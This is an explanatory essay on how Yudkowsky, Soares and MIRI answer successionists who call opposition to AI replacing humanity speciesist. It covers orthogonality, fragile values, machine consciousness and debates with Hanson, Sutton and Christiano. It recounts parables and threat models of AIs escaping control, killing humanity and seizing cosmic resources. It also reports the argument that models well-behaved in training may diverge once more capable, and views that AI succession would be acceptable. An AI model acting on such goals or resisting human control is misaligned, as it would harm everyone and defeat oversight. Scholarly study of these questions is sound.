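# Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI on AI successors: why they object to replacement and reject the charge of speciesism

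## The charge of speciesism and how Yudkowsky and MIRI answer it

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity. Its supporters sometimes accuse their opponents of speciesism, a term from the debate about animals for giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known opponents of building AI far more capable than people, reject the charge. They say they would welcome strange non-human minds, but oppose replacement because they expect the AIs that companies are now trying to build to leave almost nothing of value for humans or anyone else. Their reply combines a moral claim about which minds matter with a prediction about what AI will do, and a reader can accept either without the other.

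Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly made the most famous version of the charge against Elon Musk. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the New York Times' account of it in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page insisted that people should pursue his vision anyway, and called Musk a "specieist" (the newspaper's spelling). The MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled that Page argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse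 Now, Hopefully*.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding what it does well), has made much the same point without the insult. He asked listeners to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone, and to consider whether it would really be bad for another kind of intelligence to succeed humans. He thought it arrogant to expect the human form to last forever.

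Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an internet movement that advocates the fastest possible growth of technology and markets. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a former Google engineer who posts as "Beff Jezos". *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of positions on the end of humanity, summarises a 2022 statement of the movement's ideas. According to this summary, e/acc has no bias towards humans or human-like minds, values more intelligence in the cosmos for its own sake, and accepts more or less whatever that intelligence leads to. Its supporters find a "will of the universe" in thermodynamics, which they think favours civilizations that are better at extracting and using energy. They also predict that conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" intelligences, which think without feeling anything, so nobody need worry about them. Many people who use the e/acc label hold milder views than Verdon.

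In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel described the meeting in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be just a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson brave for coming and said that most people in the room disagreed with him, which probably wouldn't happen anywhere else in the country. The word "worthy" sets a condition, and Faggella asks guests on his podcast, The Trajectory, how people should define such a successor. In Page's contest, winning seems to be the only test. Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while still assuming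 that intelligent, conscious beings matter in the grand scheme of things. If that is right, the two camps agree on more than the charge of speciesism suggests, and much of their dispute is about which future minds would meet the standard.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI for years did technical research on making advanced AI safe, and it now campaigns to stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks the best humans at nearly everything. Soares, who earlier worked at Microsoft and Google, is MIRI's president. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where much of this dispute has taken place.

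### Why someone might oppose replacement

The charge of speciesism fits only one of several reasons for wanting humanity to survive: species preference, the view that human interests count for more because they are human. Carbon chauvinism, the belief that only biological beings can matter morally, is related, but a carbon chauvinist might care as much about elephants or aliens as about people. Partiality means caring more about one's own family, people or kind without claiming that they matter more from a neutral standpoint. For example, a mother who carries her own child out of a fire isn't claiming that the other children in the building matter less.

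Someone who judges entirely from the neutral standpoint can also oppose replacement, if they expect the new world to contain much less that is good. Scott Alexander reasons roughly like this in *Should The Future Be Human?*, where he asks whether AI successors would be conscious, whether they would be many distinct individuals, and whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. (Even an AI that only wanted paperclips would study physics, he notes, so some science comes with any goal.)

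Four invented cases, none of them from Yudkowsky or Soares, help distinguish these reasons. In the first, everybody chooses to have their brain scanned and live on as a conscious computer program, an "upload", until no biological humans remain. In the second, humanity gradually and peacefully dies out, and kind aliens with pleasures that no human could share settle the empty Earth. In the third, conscious AIs kill everyone and then build a flourishing civilization. In the fourth, machines trade, build and do research across the galaxy after humans have gone, but nobody experiences any of it.

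| Case | Species preference | Partiality | Expected loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded humans | A loss, because the biological species has ended | No loss: family and friends live on | No loss, if uploads are conscious |
| Kind aliens | A loss that the aliens cannot make good | Grief for one's own, without a claim that the world is worse | Little loss, perhaps none |
| Conscious AIs that kill everyone, then flourish | Terrible | Terrible, because the dead are one's own | The deaths count heavily, but a large enough civilization might outweigh them |
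| Machine economy that nobody experiences | Bad, because humans are gone | Bad, because one's own people are gone | Bad, because nobody is left to enjoy anything |

All three reasons are objections to the machine economy. But if the machines were in galaxies that no human would ever have reached, and the people on Earth were unharmed, only the concern about lost value would still apply.

The AIs that kill and then flourish are a problem for anyone who simply adds up value, because their flourishing could outweigh the killing. The philosopher Émile Torres, whose work *Unpicking Extinction* discusses, separates the process of going extinct from the fact of having gone extinct, so a person can be glad that a flourishing civilization exists and still condemn how it began. A commenter on the survey had trouble thinking of any murderer as a worthy successor to the victim. This objection is not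 speciesist either, because it applies equally to humans who exterminated aliens.

### What Yudkowsky has said

In December 2023, during a public row over whether e/acc's supporters minded human extinction, Yudkowsky posted that, on his model, Jezos did not care enough about Yudkowsky's prediction even to disagree with it, and was happy so long as entropy increased faster than it otherwise would. Yudkowsky then wrote an example of a reply he would have counted as substantive, which *Unpicking Extinction* quotes. In this imagined reply, Jezos predicts, as an empirical fact, that AIs of almost any design "will care about other sentient minds as ends in themselves", look on the universe with wonder, and spend time and energy on experiencing it consciously. Humanity's descendants, by which Yudkowsky evidently means these AIs, will raise to equality with themselves every human who asks for it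 and nobody who does not. They will forbid the enslavement of thinking beings, and anything worse, wherever they govern. Jezos also has to hold that others can know all this to be true, and say that he would back off if he became convinced it was false.

Nothing on the list requires the successors to be human or biological, and *Unpicking Extinction* adds that Yudkowsky made clear at the time that his view does not depend on preserving biological humans. He asks for conscious experience, concern for others, and respect for the wishes of people already alive. His objection is therefore mainly about the expected loss of value, with a separate concern for protecting people already alive. A critic could still say that wonder and sympathy are human tastes, but that would be a criticism of his values rather than a charge of speciesism.

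Yudkowsky could have portrayed Jezos more generously. The 2022 statement did predict that zombies, meaning beings without consciousness, would lose. A commenter on the survey also protested that e/acc treats entropy the way Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, treats money, as a sign that one is on the right track and not as something valuable in itself. But the prediction about zombies covers only one item on Yudkowsky's list, since a conscious AI that had beaten every unconscious rival might still keep slaves.

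Eleven months later, Yudkowsky debated Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist who created the mathematical software Mathematica and who doubted the whole vocabulary of the debate. Machine Learning Street Talk released the podcast, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, on 11 November 2024. It runs for more than four hours. They reached species succession after about twenty minutes, and consciousness and value about three minutes later. A LessWrong essay, *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories...*, quotes from an AI-generated transcript. Wolfram raised the view that only something with the exact design of a human brain can be conscious. "I don't say that," Yudkowsky replied, and Wolfram asked where the boundary was. Taken alone, Yudkowsky's denial rules out little, since someone who thought that only carbon-based life could be conscious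 might also deny that a human brain is required, because they count octopuses as conscious.

Yudkowsky said the universe "gets a little darker" whenever somebody takes a bullet in the head or dies of old age, "even though the atoms are still doing their atom things". Wolfram agreed "viscerally" but found the statement more spiritual than scientific. He thinks ethics concerns how humans happen to feel, and he could imagine people who cared more about the planet than about its inhabitants and would gladly be rid of them. He also asked how Yudkowsky would feel about digital immortality, in which a person's thread of consciousness migrates gradually from the brain into an AI until the brain fails, and whether it would preserve or destroy what Yudkowsky called fun.

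Page thought that Musk had the wrong values, whereas Wolfram doubted that any abstract standard could settle what ought to happen. Yudkowsky does not obviously need such a standard. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener who sides with Yudkowsky suggests that the pair could have said that from our point of view we do not want everyone to die, and then asked whether everyone will. That answers Wolfram well enough for practical purposes. It is less effective against a convinced successionist, who does not share that preference. Yudkowsky plainly thinks he is reporting a forecast. In a February notice about the debate, MIRI (2025) passed on his dislike of the phrase "AI risk", because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were on course for Earth.

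On 21 November 2024, ten days after the podcast appeared, Yudkowsky (2024) posted a parable about a future humanity that travels from star to star. Its ships find a world of two species: Owners, who laze or work or sleep, and Owned Ones, who only work. The visitors explain that they regard "every sapient and sentient thing that may exist" as a Person, whose pain saddens them and whose pleasure makes them happy. They add that not every people feels this sympathy. A speech by fictional characters is weaker evidence of an author's opinions than a direct challenge to Jezos, but this one contains both halves of Yudkowsky's position, that every feeling mind counts and that a mind can be intelligent without caring about this. He later put the story on LessWrong as *The Owned Ones*. One commenter there thought that including it in language models' training data might help if those models expect humans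 to trade off a model's wellbeing against its alignment (giving it the goals its makers intend).

### The answer in the book's supplement

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question of why they do not care about the values of any entities other than humans with "We do!" They claim "broad cosmopolitan values", Soares's term for wanting all sentient beings, however alien, to get what they want and enjoy it. They care about a mind's welfare even if it "runs on transistors rather than biological neurons", and even if its values are nothing like their own. This rules out carbon chauvinism, which the quoted exchange with Wolfram had left open. They want humanity to build superintelligence some day. MIRI had already written in a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", a line Torres quotes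 in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that the only alternative to racing ahead is to be "a human supremacist who thinks that only humans should exist". A civilization locked forever into the values of twenty-first-century humans sounds to them "outright dystopian".

Yudkowsky and Soares address the question of why people who welcome alien values should refuse an AI's values. They argue that most possible minds do not welcome values unlike their own. If such a mind became powerful first, it would use its lead to take the resources of its region of the universe, and no other civilization could then exist there. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the question of whether a tolerant society must tolerate those who would end tolerance. They allow that a diverse civilization in the distant future might,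 with guardrails, choose to create some minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, but they refuse to give such a mind absolute power over its neighbours.

A parable that Soares wrote in 2023 shows what they fear. An AI engineer who values complexity takes comfort in the thought that an AI's values will not be simple. The AI then burns every human for fuel, tears apart other stars, killing the alien children who live around them, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human in shape, and no two of their utterances are alike. The AI never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart, so the shows have no audience. They are complex in the technical sense and worthless. This outcome is close to the machine economy that nobody experiences, except that aliens die for it as well. The parable counts against any argument that treats more intelligence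 or more complexity as good in itself. It also counts against the reading of Yudkowsky in *Unpicking Extinction* as someone who prizes intelligently created complexity, of the kind humans produce, as an intrinsic good, because Soares is mocking complexity that nobody is there to appreciate.

Yudkowsky and Soares also see no fundamental tension between protecting people who are alive now and caring about the long-term future, including non-human minds. They think backing off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future serves both. That conclusion depends on their prediction about what AIs will value. A reader who expects superintelligence to bring conscious, happy successors soon will think delay sacrifices something valuable, and will take seriously the case of AIs that kill humanity and then flourish. The supplement answers that case with a moral argument that doesn't depend on the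 prediction. It says that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and that killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision of the future "sounds like supervillain behavior".

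## Soares's argument that concern for all minds must be built in

Killing everyone would be wrong whatever came afterwards, but Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that almost nothing good would come afterwards. Soares sketched an argument for this second claim in a short LessWrong essay in 2023. When he told people that they need to align AI, they often asked what was so great about human values, and why he favoured values that he could personally understand. He guessed that many of them cared less about any particular human desire than about a future in which all sorts of minds flourish. Soares wants that future too, and he wrote the essay mostly to say so.

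Soares opens by saying that if strange artificial or alien minds fill the future and have fun in ways that his "puny meat-brain" would struggle to understand, he will count that as a win. But he expects AIs to leave a bleak place with no fun or wonder of any sort. He adds that he is stating this position rather than arguing for it at length, in the hope that people will stop taking him for a carbon chauvinist. Most of the support therefore has to come from elsewhere, chiefly Yudkowsky's older writing.

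### The ant queen and the puppet shows

In the essay's first parable, life from Earth has spread to the stars, and humans meet the horde of an alien ant queen. The humans are delighted to find other sentient beings. The queen's drones explain that they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but the humans are too strong, so they propose to trade instead. Only the queen is sentient, and the drones want everything for her. When the humans say that one sentient being surely respects the wishes of another, the drones reply that this is a human idea.

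The drones in the story are intelligent enough to understand what the humans want, and the queen has feelings, but neither fact gives her any concern for others. Soares comments that humans may think fondly of the queen and wish her well, but that this doesn't make her wish them well. He writes that the cosmopolitan dream is about others, but that it is "written in our hearts" and not in the stars. The humans survive because they are armed. Trade between equals can keep the peace without goodwill, but it gives the weaker side little protection once the balance of power shifts.

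The second parable, which Yudkowsky and Soares reprint in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows for no audience. It begins with an AI engineer who doubts that the AI will be "monomaniacal". A colleague replies that humans would look monomaniacal to a being that wanted only titanium cubes, because humans hope to turn one galaxy after another into happy civilizations and would never spare one for cubes. All those different lives would look about the same to that being, so how varied a goal looks depends partly on what the observer cares about.

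One reader objected that a system that only predicts the next word would not escape and conquer the galaxy, since that would require a system that pursues goals. Soares has said he meant the sudden escape as a blatant caricature, so that nobody would read it as a claim about how fast AI will advance. That is a fair defence, but it also means the parable is not evidence that anything like this will happen.

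Soares then uses ice cream as an example. He prefers vanilla to chocolate but does not need an AI to share that preference. He also wants everybody to have ice cream they enjoy, and wants alien minds to feel alien satisfaction when they get whatever they desire. He thinks only this broader wish has to be built into the AI. In his view, critics take him to be demanding an AI that likes vanilla, while they assume that an AI will automatically come to hold broad cosmopolitan value, even though that is one particular and narrow thing for it to like.

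Soares says he would be thrilled if an art gallery with only an AI in it were not empty, because somebody was there to appreciate the art. He would also be thrilled by AIs that cared about sentient beings everywhere. A mind could have one of these qualities without the other. For example, the ant queen could presumably enjoy a gallery but would not build one for anybody else.

### The argument in steps

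Soares does not number his premises, but they are roughly as follows, in order, with a note on what kind of claim each one is.

1. A good future may be full of alien minds enjoying alien things. (Moral.)
2. Wanting such a future is itself a value, and humans happen to have it. (Empirical as a claim about humans; conceptual in so far as it denies that every mind must share the value.)
3. Intelligence alone does not produce this value. (Conceptual.)
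4. Current methods of building AI do not reliably instil it. (Empirical.)
5. A powerful AI without it would use the available resources for other ends. (Empirical.)
6. So cosmopolitans lose nearly everything they want. (The conclusion.)

Many successionists would accept the moral premise, so Soares thinks he and they want the same thing. The "available resources" are those in the region that life from Earth could plausibly influence, which he estimates is about a billion light years in radius. He hopes that aliens further away will do something fun with the rest.

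The claim about intelligence rests on the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on LessWrong, illustrates it with an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People could work out how to make a great many paperclips, reasoning about factories and supplies as well as they reason about anything else. If someone who only wants the money can reason this way, an agent that wants the paperclips themselves should be able to as well. The article also gives a strong form of the thesis, on which pursuing an odd goal adds no difficulty beyond the computation the goal itself requires.

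Some moral realists disagree. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the view that any sufficiently smart entity will recognise certain objective moral truths and adopt them. It is harder to defend the claim that the entity will adopt these truths than the claim that it will recognise them. A very clever mind might discover that suffering is objectively bad and still not be moved to prevent any. A realist can reply that nobody fully grasps a moral truth without being moved by it, but then grasping the truth includes caring about it, and it is no longer obvious that intelligence alone is enough for that.

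A different objection is that the orthogonality thesis shows too little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises a paper for concluding that people cannot rely on a superintelligent AI to be moral because one with strange motives is conceivable. People rely on plenty of things that are not certain, such as the sun rising and the economy behaving roughly as usual. An argument against relying on an AI to be moral has to show that an immoral one is reasonably likely. This seems right. The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligent AI is not guaranteed to be moral, and the claim that an immoral one is likely has to rest on the premise about current methods.

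Soares defended that premise in 2025 on the podcast Clearer Thinking, when the host asked why helpful chatbots should not give people hope. He said that an AI that mostly does what its makers want during training may stop doing so once it becomes more capable. He and Yudkowsky compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and in the ancestral environment a taste for sex led people to have children. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception, which let them satisfy that taste without having children. Soares therefore treats the good behaviour of current models as weak evidence about far more capable ones. Being able to describe cosmopolitan values accurately is even weaker evidence, since the drones could have described human wishes accurately too.

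One of Soares's readers suggested that humans became cosmopolitan because they lived among others of similar strength and benefited from helping them, and that they later came to value this for its own sake. If so, training AIs in groups where they benefit from cooperating might be enough to make them cosmopolitan too. Another reader imagined AIs composed of many competing specialists that come to value their own diversity. Beren Millidge made a related complaint in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, saying that people around LessWrong treat human values as arbitrary and ineffable, a set of bits that somebody has to specify, and that this is not a very good view.

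Soares does not think the values are a pure accident either. In 2022 he guessed that humanity's current approach to AI would lead to drastically worse outcomes than a random alien species would produce. He thought it plausible, though much harder to predict, that the aliens would do drastically worse than humans. This ranking makes sense only if evolved species tend to share something that matters and AIs built in the present way tend to lack it. The hopeful proposals therefore mostly suggest ways to build the concern in, rather than refute his argument. Nobody knows whether they would work, and the ant queen example gives reason to doubt the cooperative version, because her drones also cooperate when doing so is useful.

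Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to take whatever resources it can reach because more energy and matter help with almost any goal. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that such an AI might care enough about existing people to spare them. But it could do so by leaving humans a tiny share of the resources and using the rest for other ends. Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson doubt that those ends would be worthless.

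### Why a small omission could ruin the whole

The conclusion depends on some link between having other ends and having worthless ones. Without that link, an AI might pick up most of what humans value, miss a few details, and produce a future ninety per cent as good. Yudkowsky argued against this in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He thinks a future shaped by goals missing even one part of human values could lose nearly all its worth. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

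His best-known example is boredom. A mind might share almost all human values but lack the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would search for the best possible experience, find it, and replay it until the end of time across all the space it could reach.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the mind has room for a billion experiences. It can have a billion different ones, worth 50 points each on average, or a billion copies of the single best one, worth 100 points each. Without boredom, it scores the copies at 100 billion and the variety at 50 billion, so it chooses the copies. Now suppose that for humans each repetition is worth only nine-tenths of the one before. The copies then total less than 1,000 points (100 + 90 + 81 and so on), however many there are, while the variety is still worth 50 billion. By human standards, the mind has lost all but one fifty-millionth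 of the value it could have had, even though it was right about how good each experience was on its own.

The loss is so large because the mind optimizes. A person who lacked boredom would be dull company, but other people and a short life would limit the damage. A mind that searches through every possible arrangement of matter will find the one that scores best on the values it has, and that arrangement can score close to zero on the value the mind lacks.

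A critic could dispute these numbers in two ways. If every repetition kept at least a tenth of its original worth, the copies would be worth about 10 billion points, a loss of four-fifths. That would be terrible, but not "nearly all". A hedonist might also hold that bliss is just as good the billionth time, in which case the mind without boredom has chosen correctly and humans are confused. The fragility of value is partly a claim about the structure of human values, so people who disagree about those values can reasonably disagree about how fragile they are.

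*Value is Fragile* belongs with Yudkowsky's Fun Theory, a series of posts from 2008 and 2009 about what would make life worth living once people had solved their present problems. He discusses challenge, novelty, friendship and control over one's own life, among other things, and he thinks that a future of mere contentment would leave most of this out. In one post he asks whether any intelligent agent would develop boredom anyway, because trying new things is useful. He answers that it would develop only a limited version. An agent facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts should experiment early, while what it learns can still help, and then pull the best lever for the rest of time. Such an agent loses its curiosity once it has learned enough, whereas people go on wanting new things even when they know that the old one was better. This supports the view that the relevant human values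 do not come with intelligence.

### Complexity and consciousness

Variety does not seem to be what matters, though boredom might suggest it is, because the puppet shows and television static both have plenty of it. One of Soares's readers proposed aiming for "interesting" information instead, and noticed that this implicitly brings back an observer, because information has to be interesting to somebody.

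Whether anyone would be there to find it interesting depends on whether the AI is conscious. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the entity. They answer the question *Would smarter-than-human AI be conscious?* by saying that they are not sure, but "probably not".

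They give their reasons in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, from the same supplement. A superintelligence would have to be extremely good at modelling itself. It would examine its own computations, improve its methods and predict the effects of its behaviour. They guess that human self-awareness is one way of doing this and that there are others. An AI could predict and steer the world without the experience that goes with these abilities in humans, just as a submarine moves through water without swimming as people do and a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs.

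The analogies show that a function can be performed without the mechanism humans use for it, but they cannot establish that consciousness is like blood, something that one design happens to need. Consciousness might come with any sufficiently rich self-model. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's AIs are probably not conscious, though they grow less certain every year, and they don't consider it silly to worry that people may already be mistreating some of them.

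Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the book's argument doesn't depend on their guess about machine consciousness. That is true of the prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone, since an unconscious machine could do that. The claim that the future would be empty depends on the guess more. If any efficient thinking machine has experiences, a galaxy of computers running a paperclip industry would be full of experience, and cosmopolitans would have to ask whether any of it was pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even a sentient superintelligence would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing sentient minds. The ant queen fits that description, though her universe would still contain at least one being with pleasant experiences.

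### Whether broad values are only a taste for vanilla

If the cosmopolitan dream exists only in human hearts, it is hard to see why it is better than a taste for ice cream. One reader of the essay liked Soares's values but doubted that preferring them was different in kind from preferring chocolate or vanilla. The reader called it "a few degrees more meta", but nowhere near the highest level. Another reader cheerfully accepted being called a human-centric carbon chauvinist and asked why selfish desires should matter any less than broad and inclusive ones. Soares had already conceded part of this point, saying that the breadth of cosmopolitan values does not make them universally compelling and that they are still "our values".

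Yudkowsky's reply comes from a series of posts he wrote, mainly in 2008, on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. He distinguishes between where a value comes from and what it is about. Human brains produce arithmetic, but arithmetic is about numbers. Similarly, evolution and culture gave people their concern for others, but that concern is still about others.

If a pill changed Soares's favorite flavor from vanilla to chocolate, he should start eating chocolate, because his only reason for eating vanilla was that he liked it. But if a pill made him indifferent to torture, the victims would suffer as much as before. Judging by his current values, Soares would say that torture would still be bad after he took the pill, and he would refuse to take it. On Yudkowsky's account, "right" refers to a fixed standard of this sort, which does not change when someone's desires do. People know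 this standard imperfectly and can be wrong about it, as slaveholders were.

This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism, because a value that covers every feeling mind is not specific to humans, whatever its origin. It gives the ant queen no reason to change, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to. She is pursuing something other than what is right, not making a mistake about what is right, and her equivalent of the word "right" might refer to that other goal. The argument won't persuade every possible mind, but few people need one that would in order to object to torture.

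The comparison with vanilla also fails in a way that is more awkward for Soares. A taste in ice cream mostly affects the person who has it, and everyone can have the flavor they like. A wish for all minds to flourish is about what happens to everyone else, and building it into an AI would settle a new mind's character before that mind could object. A successionist could call this a larger imposition than any demand for vanilla. But anyone who builds an AI imposes some goals on it, even if only by leaving them to chance, and every way of choosing those goals reflects the builder's values.

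The word "our" is perhaps the weakest part of the reply. Scott Alexander has compared human moral views to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and separate at its edge. In ordinary life, a hedonist and an admirer of Fun Theory agree about nearly everything. But if each had a galaxy, the hedonist might fill theirs with the same blissful moment, repeated, which is the future Yudkowsky gave as an example of ruin.

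## Whether AI successors would have values worth caring about

Some critics accept that a mind can be intelligent without caring about others, but think AI successors will pick up worthwhile values from the people who build them or from competing with one another. Others think Yudkowsky and Soares judge unfamiliar values too harshly.

### Values have always changed

Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks that people fear AIs much as they fear strangers. He calls this an evolutionary mistake in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favours creatures that back their descendants, even very different ones. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in a person codes for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in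 culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, people want AIs that can share a world with them, so they are giving AIs tendencies towards love, laughter, art, law, inquiry and liberty. He says the AIs will pass these on when they help build better AIs.

Hanson compares fearing AI to banning people from leaving Earth because those in space might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. But settlers in space would have human brains, and the dispute is about whether an AI would have anything comparable. An AI that carried on none of the culture Hanson lists would hardly count as a descendant by his own definition.

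Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves too much. He takes them to say that nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that trained it, and that joyful or valuable states of mind are rare. If so, he says, the same is true of any descendants whom selection or training has changed. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", the argument would imply that we can't predict what "they" will want, should expect them to kill us, and ought to prevent them from existing. Some people replied that AIs will change faster than humans, or that human desires are less pliable. Hanson doesn't see why clock time should matter, and he thinks culture makes people quite pliable.

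Hanson had already debated this with Katja Grace, an AI researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased both conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace suggested that a core of human values, such as wanting to experience happiness, has survived all the changes. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also asked how general the core was. Somebody might not mind losing a song if hip hop survives, or hip hop if music survives, or even music if people enjoy something else complex that takes skill. He could find no principle for choosing where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. She was fairly sure that this excluded a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger.

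Hanson told Mowshowitz that visitors from the past would see us neglecting their gods and family lines and talking back to authority. Mowshowitz thought most of them would approve of our world after the initial shock, and would change their minds even about slavery. He himself would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC, which he attributed to specific features of biological humans.

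That seems the better reading of history, because four thousand years of change took place in creatures with much the same brains. The record is therefore weak evidence about minds built differently. Hanson's objection still applies to anyone who worries about AI but not about what humans might become in a billion years. Humans may have redesigned their brains by then too, so the consistent response is to worry about both.

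Richard Sutton argues that succession to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: no organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. This argument doesn't show that succession would be good, and Sutton said that bad outcomes were possible. He still encouraged people to be proud of it as the latest great stage of the universe, which went from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to designed beings that can design others. He said people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring.

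Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He suggested giving AIs decent values, as parents do with children, without planning their lives for them. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give, and said that children will always come up with values their parents find strange. But he also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. That is a large concession, because a takeover that killed everyone would be imposed on them whatever the AIs went on to value.

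Soares has named Sutton and Hanson as people who assume that whatever smart AIs decide to do will turn out to be good. In the comments on Soares's 2023 essay, Paul Christiano replied that Soares either did not understand their position or was not engaging with the important parts of it. As Christiano reconstructs it, the position does not depend on AIs becoming cosmopolitan. It accepts that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that from a human point of view it would be better if human wishes decided the future. But it holds that people should not make huge sacrifices to ensure this, or keep AIs as slaves forever, because we would not want that if our situations were reversed. On this view, we have also gained from past changes in values that our ancestors might have preferred to stop. When Christiano asked Sutton about handing over to human uploads instead, Sutton agreed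 that this would be better, all else equal, but objected, as Christiano understood him, that in practice the alternative is an attempt at a slave society.

Christiano also complained that paperclip examples only work because they assume a sterile result. If "paperclip" instead stands for something weird and alien, drawn from the same arbitrary desires that selection produces in any species, he again feels that the roles could have been reversed. Soares thought the summary was fair and said he meant his parable of the puppet shows for this case. Christiano replied that the parable is persuasive because the AI's values still sound silly and because the AI kills everyone along the way.

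He is right that the killing muddies the example, but the lack of an audience matters more than the silliness. If the AI feels nothing, there is nobody on the other side of the reversal. If it does feel, the reversal is a good reason to treat it decently once it exists, but a much weaker reason to create it, just as duties to one's children do not oblige anyone to have children. Yudkowsky and Soares are currently asking that nobody build a superintelligence, and refraining from building one does not enslave anyone.

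### Traits that are useful to have

AIs may need some of the things that people value. For example, e/acc proponents predict that conscious minds will outcompete zombies, and LessWrong commenters have made similar claims about curiosity and cooperation. One commenter thought that novelty was intrinsic to being an agent, and imagined a paperclip-maker for whom each clip was unique and stood for an important moment or idea.

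An essay on the varieties of AI doom, posted on LessWrong in 2025, explains how boredom might arise. A system that generates each step from the steps before it can get stuck repeating itself, because each repetition makes another more likely. Designers will have to build in a mechanism that breaks the loop, and human boredom may be the same mechanism working over longer periods. The essay similarly explains cooperation by arguing that AIs that want to have fun will want to have it together, and that a game only lasts if the players care somewhat whether the others are enjoying it.

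Hanson expects the market to help make AIs conscious. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says that customers who care about consciousness will want AIs that at least seem to have it, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it conscious. But Grace suspected that people might prefer a chauffeur or cook with no conscious experience.

But an AI can have a useful trait without valuing it for its own sake. One reader of the 2025 essay pointed out that a paperclip-maker could be self-aware, work with others, avoid loops and keep learning, and still only want paperclips. A mechanism that stops an AI from repeating a failed search doesn't make it want a varied universe, and Yudkowsky's ideal gambler stops exploring once there is nothing left to learn. Another reader thought that a superintelligence that didn't value its own consciousness would later get rid of it.

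These traits are also worth little to anyone else unless they take a fairly specific form. An AI could be endlessly curious about chip design and nothing else, or it could cooperate only with agents strong enough to retaliate, as the ant queen's drones do.

Humans now want friends for their own sake, although friendship evolved as a means to other ends. Evolution had to work through feelings because our ancestors could not calculate which favours would benefit them years later. A superintelligence could calculate this, so it would have less need of such feelings, although it might keep some from an earlier stage of training, when it was less capable. Yudkowsky and Soares write, in a passage of their book that Hanson quotes, that a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe, but only "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability". Hanson thinks joy is probably common. Neither side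 has much evidence, because nobody knows how to check which machines feel joy.

### Learning from human writing

Today's AIs learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, and some critics expect them to absorb human values along with the facts. Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects that even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious, and that they will share human social and moral concepts. He would bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, much as he would with human children who do not share his exact values.

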